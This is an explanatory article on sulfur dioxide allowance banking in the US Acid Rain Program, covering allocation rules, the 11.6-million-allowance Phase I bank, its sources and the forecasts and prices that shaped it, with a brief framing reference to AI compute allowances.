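# Sulfur dioxide allowance banking in the US Acid Rain Program, and what it implies for AI compute allowances

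## What was a sulfur dioxide allowance, and what could a utility do with a spare one?

The Acid Rain Program is a US federal program that limits sulfur dioxide from power plants with tradable permits, called allowances. Congress created it in Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it. The first limits took effect in 1995. EPA issues a set number of allowances for each year, and a company must give up one for every ton of sulfur dioxide its plants emit. If it has allowances left over, it can sell them or keep them for a later year. Economists call keeping them banking, and power companies banked many allowances in the program's first five years. Proposals to ration the computing power that developers use for AI raise the same question of what holders could do with unused permits.

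The program is still in force. It applies to most large fossil-fuel generating units in the contiguous United States, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program under Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments*, a recent filing to renew the program's paperwork.

### Which plants Congress capped, and why

Sulfur dioxide leaves a smokestack as a gas, changes chemically in the atmosphere and returns to the ground in rain, fog or snow. According to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary Title IV*, the country was emitting about 20 million tons a year, mostly from electric utilities burning fossil fuels. Acid rain damaged lakes, forests and buildings, and EPA suspected at the time that it also damaged health. Congress had already listed public health among the things under threat in its findings, which appear in the U.S. Code under *Findings and purposes*. In *Acid Rain and Related Programs* (2009),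 EPA attributed most of the program's monetized benefits to better health, chiefly fewer premature deaths from fine particles.

The goal that Congress wrote into the U.S. Code was a cut of ten million tons a year from the 1980 level. Utilities would get there in two steps. (Title IV also limits nitrogen oxides, but through emission rates for certain coal boilers, with no allowances to save or trade.)

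Phase I ran from 1995 through 1999 and covered large, high-emitting coal units. A "unit" in the law is an individual boiler, and a plant may have several. Participation was compulsory for units with a capacity above 100 megawatts and a 1985 emission rate of at least 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (mmBtu) of heat in the fuel, according to Ellerman and Montero (2005), *The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking in the U.S. Acid Rain*. EPA's *Acid Rain Program* overview lists 263 such units at 110 plants in 21 eastern and midwestern states. Another 182 joined as "substitution or compensating units", for a total of 445. Under the U.S. Code, an owner needed EPA's approval to substitute a unit, and the substitute then received its own allowances.

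Phase II began in 2000. It tightened the limits on the Phase I units and extended the program to nearly every fossil-fuel unit above 25 megawatts, over 2,000 in all.

### Who received allowances, and how many

Congress gave nearly all of the allowances away. The formula is short:

allowances per year = baseline heat (mmBtu) × emission rate (pounds per mmBtu) ÷ 2,000

Baseline heat is the average annual heat content of the fuel the unit burned from 1985 to 1987. Dividing by 2,000 converts pounds to tons. EPA's *Acid Rain Program SO2 Allowances Fact Sheet* gives the rate as 2.5 pounds in Phase I and 1.2 pounds in Phase II.

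Because the baseline lies in the past, nothing a utility did after 1987 changed its share. How much a company ran a boiler in 1997, for example, had no effect on its allowances. Under the U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*, a utility generally kept receiving a unit's allowances even after closing it. Units that began operating in 1996 or later, however, receive no allowances and must buy every one they use.

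There were many exceptions. The U.S. Code's *Phase II sulfur dioxide requirements* set separate formulas for small units, lignite burners, oil and gas units, and boilers that were already fairly clean. For example, a coal unit that emitted between 0.6 and 1.2 pounds in 1985 received allowances based on roughly 120 percent of its 1985 rate. Phase I units in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio, except those at three plants, shared an extra 200,000 allowances a year. EPA also reserved allowances for Phase I utilities that installed equipment able to remove at least 90 percent of a unit's sulfur dioxide.

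By Ellerman and Montero's count, these rules produced 38.09 million allowances for the five years of Phase I, an average of 7.62 million a year. EPA reports 8.7 million for 1995, 8.3 million for 1996 and about 7 million for each of the next three years.

Ellerman and Montero use an average of 9.39 million allowances a year for 2000–2009. This is made up of 8.9 million basic allowances, 0.1 million for sources that joined voluntarily, and an assumed 0.39 million in bonuses and extras. Part of the average is a forecast, because they were writing in 2005. It was slightly low, as EPA later reported 10.0 million for 2000, 9.6 million for 2001 and 9.5 million for each year from 2002 to 2008, an average of just under 9.6 million.

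From 2010 the annual issue falls to 8.95 million allowances and stays there. In the statute, Congress set a basic limit of 8.90 million and added 50,000 outside that limit for Phase I units in ten states. A bonus of up to 530,000 a year expired after 2009.

The annual cap rose in 2000 because Phase II covered more boilers, but it was tighter relative to counterfactual emissions, meaning what the covered units would have emitted without the program. Ellerman and Montero estimated these emissions, as of 1995, at 9.07 million tons for the Phase I units and 15.79 million for all the units Phase II would cover. Against those levels, the average Phase I cap required a cut of about 16 percent, and the Phase II cap a cut of about 41 percent. Utilities could foresee the larger cut because Congress had enacted both phases in the same law.

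### A compliance year, step by step

The program depends on measurement, so each unit must carry instruments that record its emissions continuously, and companies send EPA the hourly data every quarter. If data are missing and the owner cannot supply a satisfactory substitute, the U.S. Code requires EPA to treat the unit as if it had run without controls for the whole gap, so a broken monitor does not save the owner allowances.

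EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet* sets out the calendar for Phase II years. The compliance year ends on December 31, and the last quarter's emissions report is due on January 30. Companies have until March 1 (February 29 in a leap year) to move allowances into the accounts that EPA will check. This grace period of about 60 days lets a company learn its total emissions for the year before deciding whether to buy more allowances.

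EPA then deducts one allowance per ton and retires it permanently. Every allowance has a serial number, and a company may choose which ones to hand over; otherwise EPA takes those that have been in the account longest. Unused allowances stay in the account and remain valid in any future year.

A company without enough allowances to cover its emissions pays a penalty of $2,000 for each excess ton in 1990 dollars, or $3,152 for 2006 after adjusting for inflation. It must also surrender an allowance for each excess ton, normally from the next year's allocation, so paying the penalty does not replace the allowance. Allowances sold for an average of $185 in 2001, according to Ellerman and Montero. At prices like that, a utility had no financial reason to choose the penalty, and in 2008 EPA found every facility in compliance.

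### Saving allowed, borrowing forbidden

A utility could use a spare allowance to cover emissions from another of its boilers, sell it, or keep it for later. The buyer need not be a power company, since brokers, environmental groups and private citizens may also hold accounts. Some buyers retire allowances so that nobody can use them.

In the U.S. Code, Congress ordered EPA to let holders carry unused allowances forward and add them to those issued for later years. It set no expiry date and no limit on the number saved. It also said expressly that Phase I allowances would count in Phase II, so an allowance saved under the loose first cap still covered a full ton of emissions under the tight second one.

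Borrowing, or using a future year's allowance now, is illegal. Each allowance has a vintage, the earliest year in which it can cover emissions. Companies may still trade allowances years before then, and EPA auctions some of them seven years early. In March 2009, for example, it sold allowances that nobody could use until 2016. A utility short of allowances today can therefore sell some of its later vintages and buy current ones from a company with a surplus, but this doesn't increase the number of allowances the industry as a whole can use now.

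The rule is easy to write down. Let B(t) be the bank at the end of year t, meaning all unused allowances that holders carry forward. Let a(t) be the allowances issued for that year and e(t) the year's emissions. Then

B(t) = B(t−1) + a(t) − e(t), and B(t) can never be less than zero.

With banking, total emissions since 1995 only have to stay within the total number of allowances issued since then, whereas without it each year's emissions would have to stay within a(t), that year's issue. EPA says in its allowance fact sheet that the limit of 8.95 million "effectively caps emissions" at that many tons annually. This is imprecise, because the limit applies to the number of allowances issued each year, and emissions in a given year can exceed it while a bank exists. Congress knew this, since the statute requires EPA to disregard carried-forward allowances when it applies the 8.90-million limit.

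### One boiler's account

For example, a coal unit with a baseline of 40 million mmBtu would get 50,000 allowances a year in Phase I, at 2.5 pounds per mmBtu, and 24,000 in Phase II, at 1.2 pounds. That size is realistic, since the Code of Federal Regulations' *Initial allocations for phase I and phase II* (2022) lists 47,341 allowances a year for unit 1 of the Harrison plant in West Virginia, plus 1,279 held back for EPA's auctions and sales. The example leaves out that small deduction and any trimming of Phase II shares to fit the national limit.

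Suppose the unit would have emitted 60,000 tons a year without the program, but its owner switches to lower-sulfur coal in 1995 and cuts emissions to 35,000 tons a year from then on.

| Year | Allowances issued | Tons emitted | Saved or used | Savings at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 50,000 | 35,000 | +15,000 | 15,000 |
| 1997 | 50,000 | 35,000 | +15,000 | 45,000 |
| 1999 | 50,000 | 35,000 | +15,000 | 75,000 |
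| 2000 | 24,000 | 35,000 | −11,000 | 64,000 |
| 2003 | 24,000 | 35,000 | −11,000 | 31,000 |
| 2005 | 24,000 | 35,000 | −11,000 | 9,000 |
| 2006 | 24,000 | 35,000 | −11,000 | 2,000 short |

The unit's abatement, which is counterfactual emissions minus actual emissions, is 25,000 tons every year. In Phase I the law required only 10,000 tons. The other 15,000 are over-compliance, meaning that the unit emitted less than the year's new allowances would cover, and the owner saved the unused allowances. From 2000 the new allocation requires 36,000 tons of abatement, so the owner covers the shortfall by drawing down 11,000 saved allowances a year. The 75,000 allowances saved in Phase I last for six full years and most of a seventh.

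In early 2007 the owner finds it is 2,000 allowances short for 2006. It can buy them before March 1, or transfer them from another of its plants. If it does neither, it owes a penalty of about $6.3 million and loses 2,000 allowances from its next allocation. Covering a shortfall with next year's allowances is the closest the program comes to borrowing, and Congress attached the penalty to it.

Over the twelve years the boiler emits 420,000 tons against 418,000 allowances issued, so banking changes the timing of its emissions but barely changes the total. Without banking, the owner could have emitted 50,000 tons a year until the end of 1999 and would then have had to cut to 24,000 at once. Whether the steady path is cheaper depends on how marginal abatement cost, the cost of avoiding one more ton, differs between the early and later years.

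### Limits on a saved allowance

Title I of the Clean Air Act protects local air quality through national standards and state plans to meet them, and the resulting emission limits apply however many allowances a company holds. If the state allowed the boiler in the example to emit only 30,000 tons a year, its 75,000 saved allowances would not let it emit 35,000. The owner could still sell them or use them at a plant with more room under its local limits.

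Congress also left state utility regulators free to set electricity rates as before and to review whether a utility had handled its allowances prudently.

A banked allowance was also less secure than the word "bank" suggests. Under the U.S. Code, an allowance is a "limited authorization to emit" and not a property right, and the federal government may limit or terminate it. A utility that cut emissions early, in 1996, to emit more in 2006 was relying on Congress and EPA to leave the terms alone for a decade. Later rules did change what an allowance was worth.

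## How large a surplus built up in 1995–1999, and what was it made of?

By the end of 1999 companies had saved 11.6 million allowances, enough to cover more than two years of emissions from the units then in the program. The table combines EPA's *1996 Compliance Report* (1997), which also covers 1995, with its *1997 Compliance Report*, *1998 Compliance Report* (1999) and *1999 Compliance Report* (2000). Figures are in millions.

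| Year | Allowances issued | Tons emitted | Added to the bank | Bank at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 8.74 | 5.30 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| 1996 | 8.30 | 5.43 | 2.84 | 6.28 |
| 1997 | 7.15 | 5.47 | 1.68 | 7.96 |
| 1998 | 6.97 | 5.30 | 1.67 | 9.63 |
| 1999 | 6.99 | 4.94 | 1.98 | 11.61 |
| Total | 38.14 | 26.45 | 11.61 | |

More than half of the banked allowances were saved in 1995 and 1996. Emissions barely changed between 1995 and 1998, so the slowdown in saving after 1996 came from a smaller supply of allowances. EPA issued 1.15 million fewer in 1997 than in 1996, mainly because it gave out far fewer bonus allowances for scrubbers, the equipment that removes sulfur dioxide from a boiler's exhaust. In 1999 emissions fell by 350,000 tons and saving picked up again.

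The columns don't subtract exactly. EPA deducted up to about 20,000 allowances a year under special Phase I rules, and in early 2000 the accounts held about 62,000 fewer allowances than that year's new allowances plus those carried over. These differences probably explain why Ellerman and Montero give a slightly larger bank of 11.65 million, or 30 percent of all allowances issued in Phase I. They are too small to affect anything below.

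By 2000, less than half of the bank was in the accounts of Phase I units. EPA counted 6.75 million allowances in other accounts, belonging to units that would enter the program in 2000 and to holders of general accounts. Three years earlier, these other accounts had held 2.76 million of the 6.28 million allowances then banked. A utility saving for Phase II could have kept allowances in any of these accounts, so the shift is weak evidence about who meant to use them.

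### What the cap required and what utilities did

Some arithmetic connects the bank to abatement. Over the five years,

bank = abatement − required abatement,

where required abatement is counterfactual emissions minus the allowances issued. Ellerman and Montero estimate that the units receiving allowances would have emitted about 48 million tons without the program. They actually emitted a little over 26 million, so abatement was about 21 million tons. Keeping within the 38 million allowances would have taken only about 10 million. Utilities therefore cut roughly twice as much as the cap required, and the excess is the bank.

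The bank was about 11.6 million allowances regardless of what the units would have emitted without the program, because EPA measured actual emissions and counted the allowances. Counterfactual emissions appear in both terms and cancel out. They only affect how much of the bank to credit to deliberate cuts.

That estimate is somewhat uncertain. Ellerman and Montero's banking model starts from 9.07 million tons a year for the Phase I units and assumes growth of 0.65 percent a year, which gives about 46 million tons over the five years. On that figure, utilities abated 19.5 million tons, while the cap required about 8 million. The two estimates may cover slightly different sets of units, since many joined or left during those years. On either estimate, utilities abated at least twice what the cap required.

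### Scrubbers and low-sulfur coal

The cuts came mainly from scrubbers and low-sulfur coal, which Zipper, of Virginia Polytechnic Institute, found to be the dominant methods in the 1995 compliance data. Scrubbers supplied about 44 percent of abatement in 1995 and 40 percent in 1999, and low-sulfur coal supplied the rest. Those shares of 21 million tons come to roughly 9 million tons from scrubbers and 12 million from low-sulfur coal.

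Running boilers less also cuts emissions, but it was not an important source of the surplus. EPA found that utilization of the 263 units Congress had listed for Phase I rose by 4 percent in 1996, 3 percent in 1997 and half a percent in 1998, then fell by just under 1 percent in 1999. In 1999 these units ran about 7 percent more than in 1995 and emitted 2 percent less. EPA also reported that the units in the program in 1999 emitted an average of 1.86 pounds of sulfur dioxide per mmBtu that year, down from 3.37 in 1990.

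Switching to lower-sulfur coal is easier to undo than building a scrubber. In 1996 emissions from the listed units rose by about 315,000 tons, and EPA looked into the largest changes. Several units with big increases had run more and had also gone back to higher-sulfur coal, because both the coal and the allowances to cover its emissions had become cheap. Another unit with a big increase had trouble with its scrubber. Several of the largest decreases came from new scrubbers or heavier use of existing ones.

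### Cheap coal from Wyoming

The Powder River Basin in Wyoming produces large amounts of low-sulfur coal, but it is far from the power plants of the Midwest, so freight makes up much of the price utilities there pay. Congress largely deregulated the railroads in 1980, and freight rates for western coal fell. As a result, low-sulfur coal became cheaper than higher-sulfur coal for some midwestern plants.

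Emissions began falling well before the program started. In *Why Are Allowance Prices So Low?*, Ellerman and Montero (1996) found that utility emissions fell from 1985 to 1993 for reasons largely unrelated to Title IV. They concluded that the main reason was the decline in rail rates for low-sulfur western coal delivered to higher-sulfur midwestern plants. This left less sulfur to remove, which made allowances cheaper than expected. They repeated the finding in a journal article, *The declining trend in sulfur dioxide emissions*.

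The allocation formula used a fixed baseline and emission rate, so it did not adjust for this decline. Suppose a listed plant had bought western coal since 1991 purely to save money, and its emission rate had dropped to 2.2 pounds per mmBtu. It would still receive allowances at 2.5 pounds. If it burned as much fuel as in the baseline years, its owner could bank 12 percent of its allowances every year without making any effort to cut sulfur emissions.

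Any estimate of how much of the bank arose in this way depends on how well the counterfactual accounts for the earlier fall in emissions. Ellerman and Montero had documented that fall and thought they could estimate the starting level of counterfactual emissions "with considerable accuracy". How many more plants would have switched to western coal after 1995 anyway, as it kept getting cheaper, is harder to know.

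Kunce, Hamilton and Gerking take the most skeptical position. They estimated a model of mines, railroads and utilities and found that the railroads hauling Powder River coal had significant monopoly power over freight charges. From this they inferred that tradable permits had no effect on how much low-sulfur coal utilities burned, and they attributed the increase in its use to falling mining and rail costs. Presumably they reasoned that allowances made low-sulfur coal worth more to utilities, and railroads raised freight charges to capture the added value.

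In the extreme case, all 12 million tons of abatement from low-sulfur coal would have happened anyway. Counterfactual emissions would then be about 36 million tons, below the 38 million allowances that EPA issued. The Phase I cap would have required no cuts from the industry as a whole, and about 2 million allowances would have been left over with no effort. But most of the bank, the other 9 million or so allowances, would still reflect real abatement from scrubbers, because they cost money to build and run and a utility has little reason to want one without a limit on sulfur.

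The extreme assumption is probably too strong. In *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments* (2004), Curtis Moore, a former Senate committee counsel and a harsh critic of the program, complained that the innovation it stimulated went into new railroad tracks, loading systems and other ways of bringing Powder River coal to market, rather than into cleaner ways of generating power. If he is right about the railroads, the program was partly responsible for the cheap freight. But it can't have started the trend, which was under way five years before Congress passed the law.

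### Allowances beyond the basic allocation

The surplus also depended on how many allowances EPA issued, and the basic allocation to the listed units was less than three-quarters of the total. The breakdown below sums the yearly figures in EPA's 1999 report, in millions.

| Source of allowances, 1995–1999 | Issued | Tons emitted | Surplus | Share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic allocation to the 263 listed units | 27.75 | 23.00 | 4.75 | 41% |
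| Substitution and compensating units | 5.49 | 3.16 | 2.33 | 20% |
| Scrubber bonuses, auctions and smaller programs | 4.89 | 0.28 | 4.61 | 39% |

The bottom row consists mostly of scrubber bonuses, officially called Phase I extension allowances. A utility that planned to install a scrubber could apply for an extension plan. Under the plans, 19 "control units" had until 1997 to cut their emissions by 90 percent, and 61 "transfer units" reassigned their obligations to a control unit. Both kinds of unit received extra allowances for 1995 and 1996 to cover emissions above their basic allocations. Control units also received extra allowances for 1997 through 1999.

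The U.S. Code limited the reserve for these plans to 3.50 million allowances, and EPA distributed 3.5 million. More than four-fifths of them were for the first two years, which is why the number of allowances issued fell so sharply in 1997.

Contrary to the plans' assumption, utilities as a group did not need extra allowances while they were building. The listed units emitted 4.45 million tons in 1995 and 4.77 million in 1996, below their basic allocation of 5.55 million in each year. Some units surely used their bonuses, but others saved more of their basic allocation, and the industry carried forward as many allowances as if it had banked every bonus. The bonuses therefore correspond to about 30 percent of the bank.

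Utilities did have to install the scrubbers, and from 1997 EPA checked each control unit every year. All 19 met the 90 percent requirement each time. Some control and transfer units exceeded a separate limit on their total emissions, so their owners gave up about 214,000 allowances over three years.

The remaining sources of allowances were small. EPA supplied 150,000 allowances a year through auctions, but it had withheld these from the initial allocation, so they were not a net addition. Small refineries that removed sulfur from diesel fuel received 25,000 to 30,000 a year.

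### Units that joined voluntarily

Substitution units, which owners could bring into Phase I before the law required it, were a more doubtful source of the surplus. This provision was meant to let a utility cut emissions wherever it was cheapest, and Montero studied it in *Volunteering for market-based environmental regulation*. Compensating units, which made up for lower output at a listed unit, were rare for most of the period. EPA counted one in 1996, compared with 160 substitution units.

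Letting owners choose which units to enter created a problem. Suppose a unit's historic record entitles it to 10,000 allowances a year. If it has since moved to cheaper western coal and would emit 7,000 tons anyway, entering it gives the owner 3,000 spare allowances a year without any further cuts, worth about $390,000 at the mid-1995 price of about $130 each. If the unit's emissions had instead risen to 13,000 tons, the owner would have to cut 3,000 tons or buy 3,000 allowances, and so would have good reason to keep it out until 2000.

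Economists call this adverse selection. For a volunteer,

allowances saved = (allocation − counterfactual) + (counterfactual − actual).

Only the second bracket measures abatement. The first counts allowances the owner receives without cutting emissions, and someone can use them later to emit sulfur dioxide that the program would otherwise have prevented.

In *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, Montero found that many units had volunteered and that most of them would have emitted less than their allocation anyway. He also judged that the voluntary provision had a rather small effect on the market's overall performance.

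EPA's data fit this account. The volunteers emitted about 64 percent of their allocation in 1995 and 52 percent in 1999. In 1997, EPA found that 24 percent of them had not run, for the second year in a row. A boiler that had burned coal in the mid-1980s but stood idle a decade later could receive allowances for emissions it no longer produced.

*Optimal Design of a Phase-in Emissions Trading Program with Voluntary Compliance Options* (Montero 1997) treats voluntary participation as a trade-off. The regulator wants volunteers that can cut emissions cheaply, but doesn't know what each unit would emit without joining or what its cuts would cost. A more generous allocation attracts more of the cheap cuts but also gives away more unearned permits. Montero showed that a regulator can avoid this problem if it is free to set the allocations of compulsory and voluntary participants together. EPA did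 not have that freedom because Congress had fixed the formula for the listed units.

The excess was at most 2.33 million allowances, the volunteers' whole surplus, which equals 20 percent of the bank. It would be that large only if the volunteers had made no cuts at all. A middling case seems more likely. If they cut their emissions by a quarter, they would otherwise have emitted 4.2 million tons, so 1.3 million of their 5.5 million allowances were excess, equal to 11 percent of the bank. The quarter is only an illustration, but an excess of one or two million allowances would fit both Montero's finding and his view that the overall effect was small.

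No more than ten units joined a separate "opt-in" program for sources that the law did not otherwise cover, and together they saved about 60,000 allowances.

### How far "early reduction" describes the surplus

EPA said that the banked allowances used to cover a rise in emissions in 2003 came from "large, early" reductions. This is a fair description of actual emissions in Phase I. Ellerman and Montero estimate that utilities had avoided emitting about 21 million tons by the end of 1999, nearly two tons for every allowance in the bank.

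It is less accurate as an account of where the allowances came from. Without the 3.5 million bonus allowances for scrubbers, the same emissions would have left a bank of about 8.1 million. Excluding the volunteers' entire surplus as well reduces it to about 5.8 million. So between 50 and 70 percent of the bank came from emitting less than the ordinary allocations permitted. These figures are rough, partly because utilities might have built fewer scrubbers without the bonuses.

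The bonus allowances raised the total that utilities could emit over the life of the program by 3.5 million tons, and the extra allowances for volunteers probably added another million or two. Neither undid any of the early cuts. Whether the bonuses were worth it depends on how many scrubbers utilities built because of them.

The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that supports emissions trading, used the stricter measure to argue for the program. It compared Phase I emissions with the basic allocations alone and pointed out that emissions were still substantially lower. This is a good comparison because it excludes the bonus allowances, but it does not account for the effect of cheap coal, since the basic allocations were also based on fuel use from the 1980s.

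Moore disputed the credit on other grounds, arguing that any savings almost certainly came from the cap and not the trading, since "it costs less to do less". He also thought the environmental gains had been slight, noting that 41 percent of lakes in the Adirondack Mountains of New York remained acidic 14 years after Congress passed the law. But the lakes are poor evidence against the early cuts, because EPA partly attributed their slow recovery to soils that had lost the ability to neutralize acid and to the long lag between a fall in pollution and ecosystem recovery.

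His point about trading is stronger, because utilities also over-complied where they could not bank reductions. Title IV's limits on nitrogen oxides let a company average its emission rates across boilers, but not save a reduction for a later year. In 1996 the units under those limits averaged 18 percent below the required rate, while sulfur dioxide emissions were 35 percent below that year's allowances, according to EPA. The two programs differ in many ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of the sulfur dioxide over-compliance would have happened even without banking.

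## Why did utilities cut more than the law required?

A utility that avoided an extra ton of sulfur dioxide in late 1999 could emit an extra ton in 2000, when avoiding it would have cost roughly three times as much. Utilities could foresee this, so they had good reason to save allowances. But they ordered scrubbers and signed coal contracts when forecasts of allowance prices were far too high, so some of the surplus may have been unintended.

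### The jump in costs in January 2000

In *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading*, Ellerman and Montero (2002) attributed the incentive to save allowances to the program's two-phase design. Without banking, avoiding the last ton of sulfur dioxide would have cost much more as soon as Phase II began.

The figures in Ellerman and Montero's 2005 paper are enough to estimate the jump. They assume that marginal abatement cost rises in a straight line with the amount of abatement:

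marginal cost = α × (counterfactual emissions − allowances issued)

α is the number of dollars that each additional million tons a year adds to the marginal cost. Quantities below are in millions of tons, and costs are in 2001 dollars.

| | End of Phase I | Start of Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual emissions, 1995 | 9.07 | 15.79 |
| After five years' growth at 0.65 percent | 9.37 | 16.31 |
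| Allowances issued per year (average) | 7.62 | 9.39 |
| Abatement required without banking | 1.75 | 6.92 |
| α | 31.3 | 26 |
| Marginal cost per ton | $55 | $180 |

α is lower in Phase II because utilities could spread their cuts over more boilers. Ellerman and Montero put the ratio between the two values at 0.83, the share of abatement that the Phase I units supplied in 2000–2002.

The dollar amounts are rough. Ellerman and Montero chose 26 to make their model match 2001 allowance prices, which nobody knew in 1995. Using average caps also exaggerates the jump somewhat, because EPA issued fewer allowances in 1999 than the Phase I average and more in 2000 than the Phase II average. With the actual numbers for those two years, marginal cost still more than doubles, from about $75 to about $164.

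Saving allowances was profitable even at the start of the program. On the same assumptions, the last ton that utilities had to cut in 1995 would have cost about $45. At a real interest rate of 4 percent, avoiding a $180 expense five years later was worth about $148 in 1995. A utility could therefore spend well over $45 to cut an extra ton, bank the allowance, and still save money.

This advantage shrinks as companies save more allowances. Extra cuts in Phase I use up the cheap options, and the saved allowances reduce the cuts companies need to make in Phase II. Companies stop gaining from further saving once the cost of cutting another ton in Phase II exceeds the Phase I cost only by the interest.

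### What utilities planned before the program began

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, examined utilities' plans between October 1993 and October 1994, before the first limits took effect. According to GAO's *Allowance Trading Offers an Opportunity to Reduce Emissions at Less Cost* (1994), most utilities intended to save their surplus allowances for Phase II. They had decided to cut more than the law required because they expected each ton of reductions to cost less in Phase I than in Phase II. Some wanted to delay building expensive scrubbers until a few years after 2000. Others expected to sell their allowances later at a higher price.

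GAO's consultant used utilities' latest compliance strategies to project that Phase I units would emit 5.47 million tons in 1997, against a limit of 7.57 million. EPA later measured 5.47 million tons for that year. The match must be partly luck, and the two figures may not cover the same boilers, but the projection shows that before the program started, utilities were planning a surplus of about two million tons a year.

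Buyers were looking ahead too. In 1993, 65 of the 171 bids at EPA's auctions were for allowances that nobody could use until 2000 or later. A year later, 181 of 284 bids were for such allowances, according to Energy Daily's *EPA rates second allowance auction a success*.

### Forecasts of the bank

Analysts agreed that utilities would bank allowances but disagreed about how many. In August 1993 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organization, expected a bank of between 5 and 10 million tons, probably toward the upper end. Resources Data International, a consulting firm, caused a small sensation in mid-1995, as the first emissions reports were coming in, by predicting 15 million. Even with a full year's data, EPRI's 1997 forecast still ranged from 10 to 15 million. The bank turned out to be 11.6 million.

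Ellerman and Montero, who collected these forecasts, also attribute a forecast of 2 million tons to GAO, but this appears to be a misreading. GAO's chart shows a surplus of 2.1 million tons for 1997 alone, and five years at that rate would total about 10.5 million. If so, the forecasts were closer together than the often-repeated range of 2 to 10 million suggests, and GAO's was among the most accurate.

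### Forecasts of the price, and the prices that followed

Forecasts of the allowance price were much less accurate. Early studies put the cost of compliance at around $300 a ton, and the few private trades before the first auction took place at $250 to $300. EPRI's detailed forecast was $250 in 1992 dollars, or $273 in 1995 dollars.

EPA held its first allowance auction in March 1993. The clearing price, which is the lowest successful bid, was $131. Buyers had little idea what an allowance was worth, and their bids ranged from 26 cents to $450. The prices below are from the auctions of allowances that could be used soonest, and come from EPA's *1993 SO2 Allowance Auction* and its pages for 1994, 1995, 1996, 1998 and 1999.

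| Auction | Clearing price |
|---|---|
| 1993 | $131 |
| 1994 | $150 |
| 1995 | $130 |
| 1996 | $66 |
| 1998 | $115 |
| 1999 | $201 |

Some economists and GAO at first blamed the auction's design for low allowance prices. But prices also fell in the private market, where most trading took place. Montero and Ellerman (1998) report in *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices* that private market prices reached a low of just under $70 in early 1996 and did not return to the 1993 auction price until April 1998.

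Forecasters' main error was missing the spread of cheap western coal, which left utilities with less sulfur to remove than EPRI had assumed. Allowance prices fell again when the 1995 emissions reports showed this.

However, a low price does not by itself mean that the surplus was unwanted. In *SO2 Allowance Trading*, Bohi and Burtraw (1997) argued that allowances were cheap because utilities had managed to delay the most expensive investments. Bohi and Burtraw discounted those future costs to the present and got a figure close to the market price.

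Buyers paid $66 or more for an allowance because they could save it for later years. Companies used only 5.3 million of the 8.7 million allowances issued for 1995, so an allowance valid only in that year would have been close to worthless.

### Scrubbers already ordered

A scrubber takes two to three years to contract for and build, so a utility that wanted one running in 1995 had to commit the money by 1993, when it still expected allowances to cost about $300. A fall in allowance prices should lead utilities to cut less, since buying an allowance for a ton of emissions becomes cheaper than avoiding it, but these utilities had committed the money before prices fell.

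Montero and Ellerman report that the scrubbers built for the program cost an average of $267 per ton removed in 1995, including capital. At an allowance price of $130, most of them would not have been worth building. But running an existing scrubber cost only about $65 a ton. Its owner could spend $65 to avoid a ton and keep an allowance worth $130, so it made sense to keep running it. Even the 1996 auction price of $66 was barely low enough for an owner to consider switching a scrubber off.

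Owners ran boilers harder after fitting them with scrubbers. The 27 units with new scrubbers operated at an average of 62 percent of capacity in 1988–1994 and 79 percent in 1995–1997. The average at the other listed units rose only from 56 to 60 percent.

Montero and Ellerman explain the difference with an example in which the fuel for a kilowatt-hour costs 1.00 cent before the program. With allowances at $150, a boiler without a scrubber costs 1.30 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, including allowances. High-sulfur coal becomes cheaper because most plants stop buying it, and a boiler with a scrubber can burn it for 1.07 cents, including scrubbing. Utilities therefore moved generation to the scrubbed boilers, and this produced more cheap abatement than anyone had forecast.

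Utilities also built scrubbers for reasons other than expected allowance prices. Montero and Ellerman set aside 579,000 tons of reductions from scrubbers that did not make economic sense even at EPRI's forecast price. Many of these scrubbers belonged to a federal program to demonstrate cleaner coal technology, and utilities also faced political pressure to protect local miners of high-sulfur coal. Almost all the new scrubbers earned bonus allowances, but Ellerman and Montero judged that the ordinary allowances a scrubber freed up mattered far more to the decision to build it.

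### Coal contracts, and what utilities could undo

A contract can make even a switch to low-sulfur coal hard to reverse. Some utilities expected this coal to become more expensive once the program began, so they agreed to fixed prices in advance. Once a utility had committed to buying the coal, it saved nothing by switching back. Some contracts covered all of Phase I, while others lasted only two or three years.

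These contracts probably locked in much less abatement than scrubbers did. Montero and Ellerman searched a published guide to coal contracts and found long-term agreements that accounted for 115,000 tons of the reductions in 1995, while the program's scrubbers accounted for 1.73 million tons. The guide may have missed some contracts, and the 2005 paper describes the amount under contract as undetermined.

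Utilities without such contracts could buy whatever coal was cheapest. EPA found in 1996 that several of them went back to higher-sulfur coal when allowances became cheap. Ellerman and Montero think the adjustment was much larger than those cases suggest. They estimate that utilities had planned to avoid another one or two million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1995 by switching coal, but canceled or quickly reversed these plans as prices fell. They inferred this from the size of the forecasting error, and nobody counted the canceled plans.

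### How much of the surplus was an accident?

Montero and Ellerman (1998) started from EPRI's forecast and corrected its assumptions one at a time. Each row below includes the corrections above it. Bank sizes are in millions of allowances at the end of 1999, and prices are in 1995 dollars.

| Correction | Price in 1995 | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI's original assumptions | $273 | 8.15 |
| Cheaper western coal | $173 | 9.32 |
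| Voluntary units and credits for early reductions | $163 | 11.34 |
| Heavier use of boilers with scrubbers | $151 | 11.67 |
| Commitments that utilities could not reverse | $106 | 14.50 |

Western coal accounts for 60 percent of the fall in price and irreversible commitments for 27 percent. The final price is almost exactly the actual 1995–96 average of $105.

Including the irreversible commitments improves the model's price estimate but worsens its estimate of the bank. The bank ended up at about 11.6 million allowances, close to the 11.67 million the model predicts without the commitments. Adding them makes the prediction nearly 3 million too large. Montero and Ellerman could not have known this in 1998. The close match shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the model uses a 6 percent interest rate and a lower one would produce more saving. But the overshoot suggests that utilities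 were able to undo more of these commitments than the model assumes.

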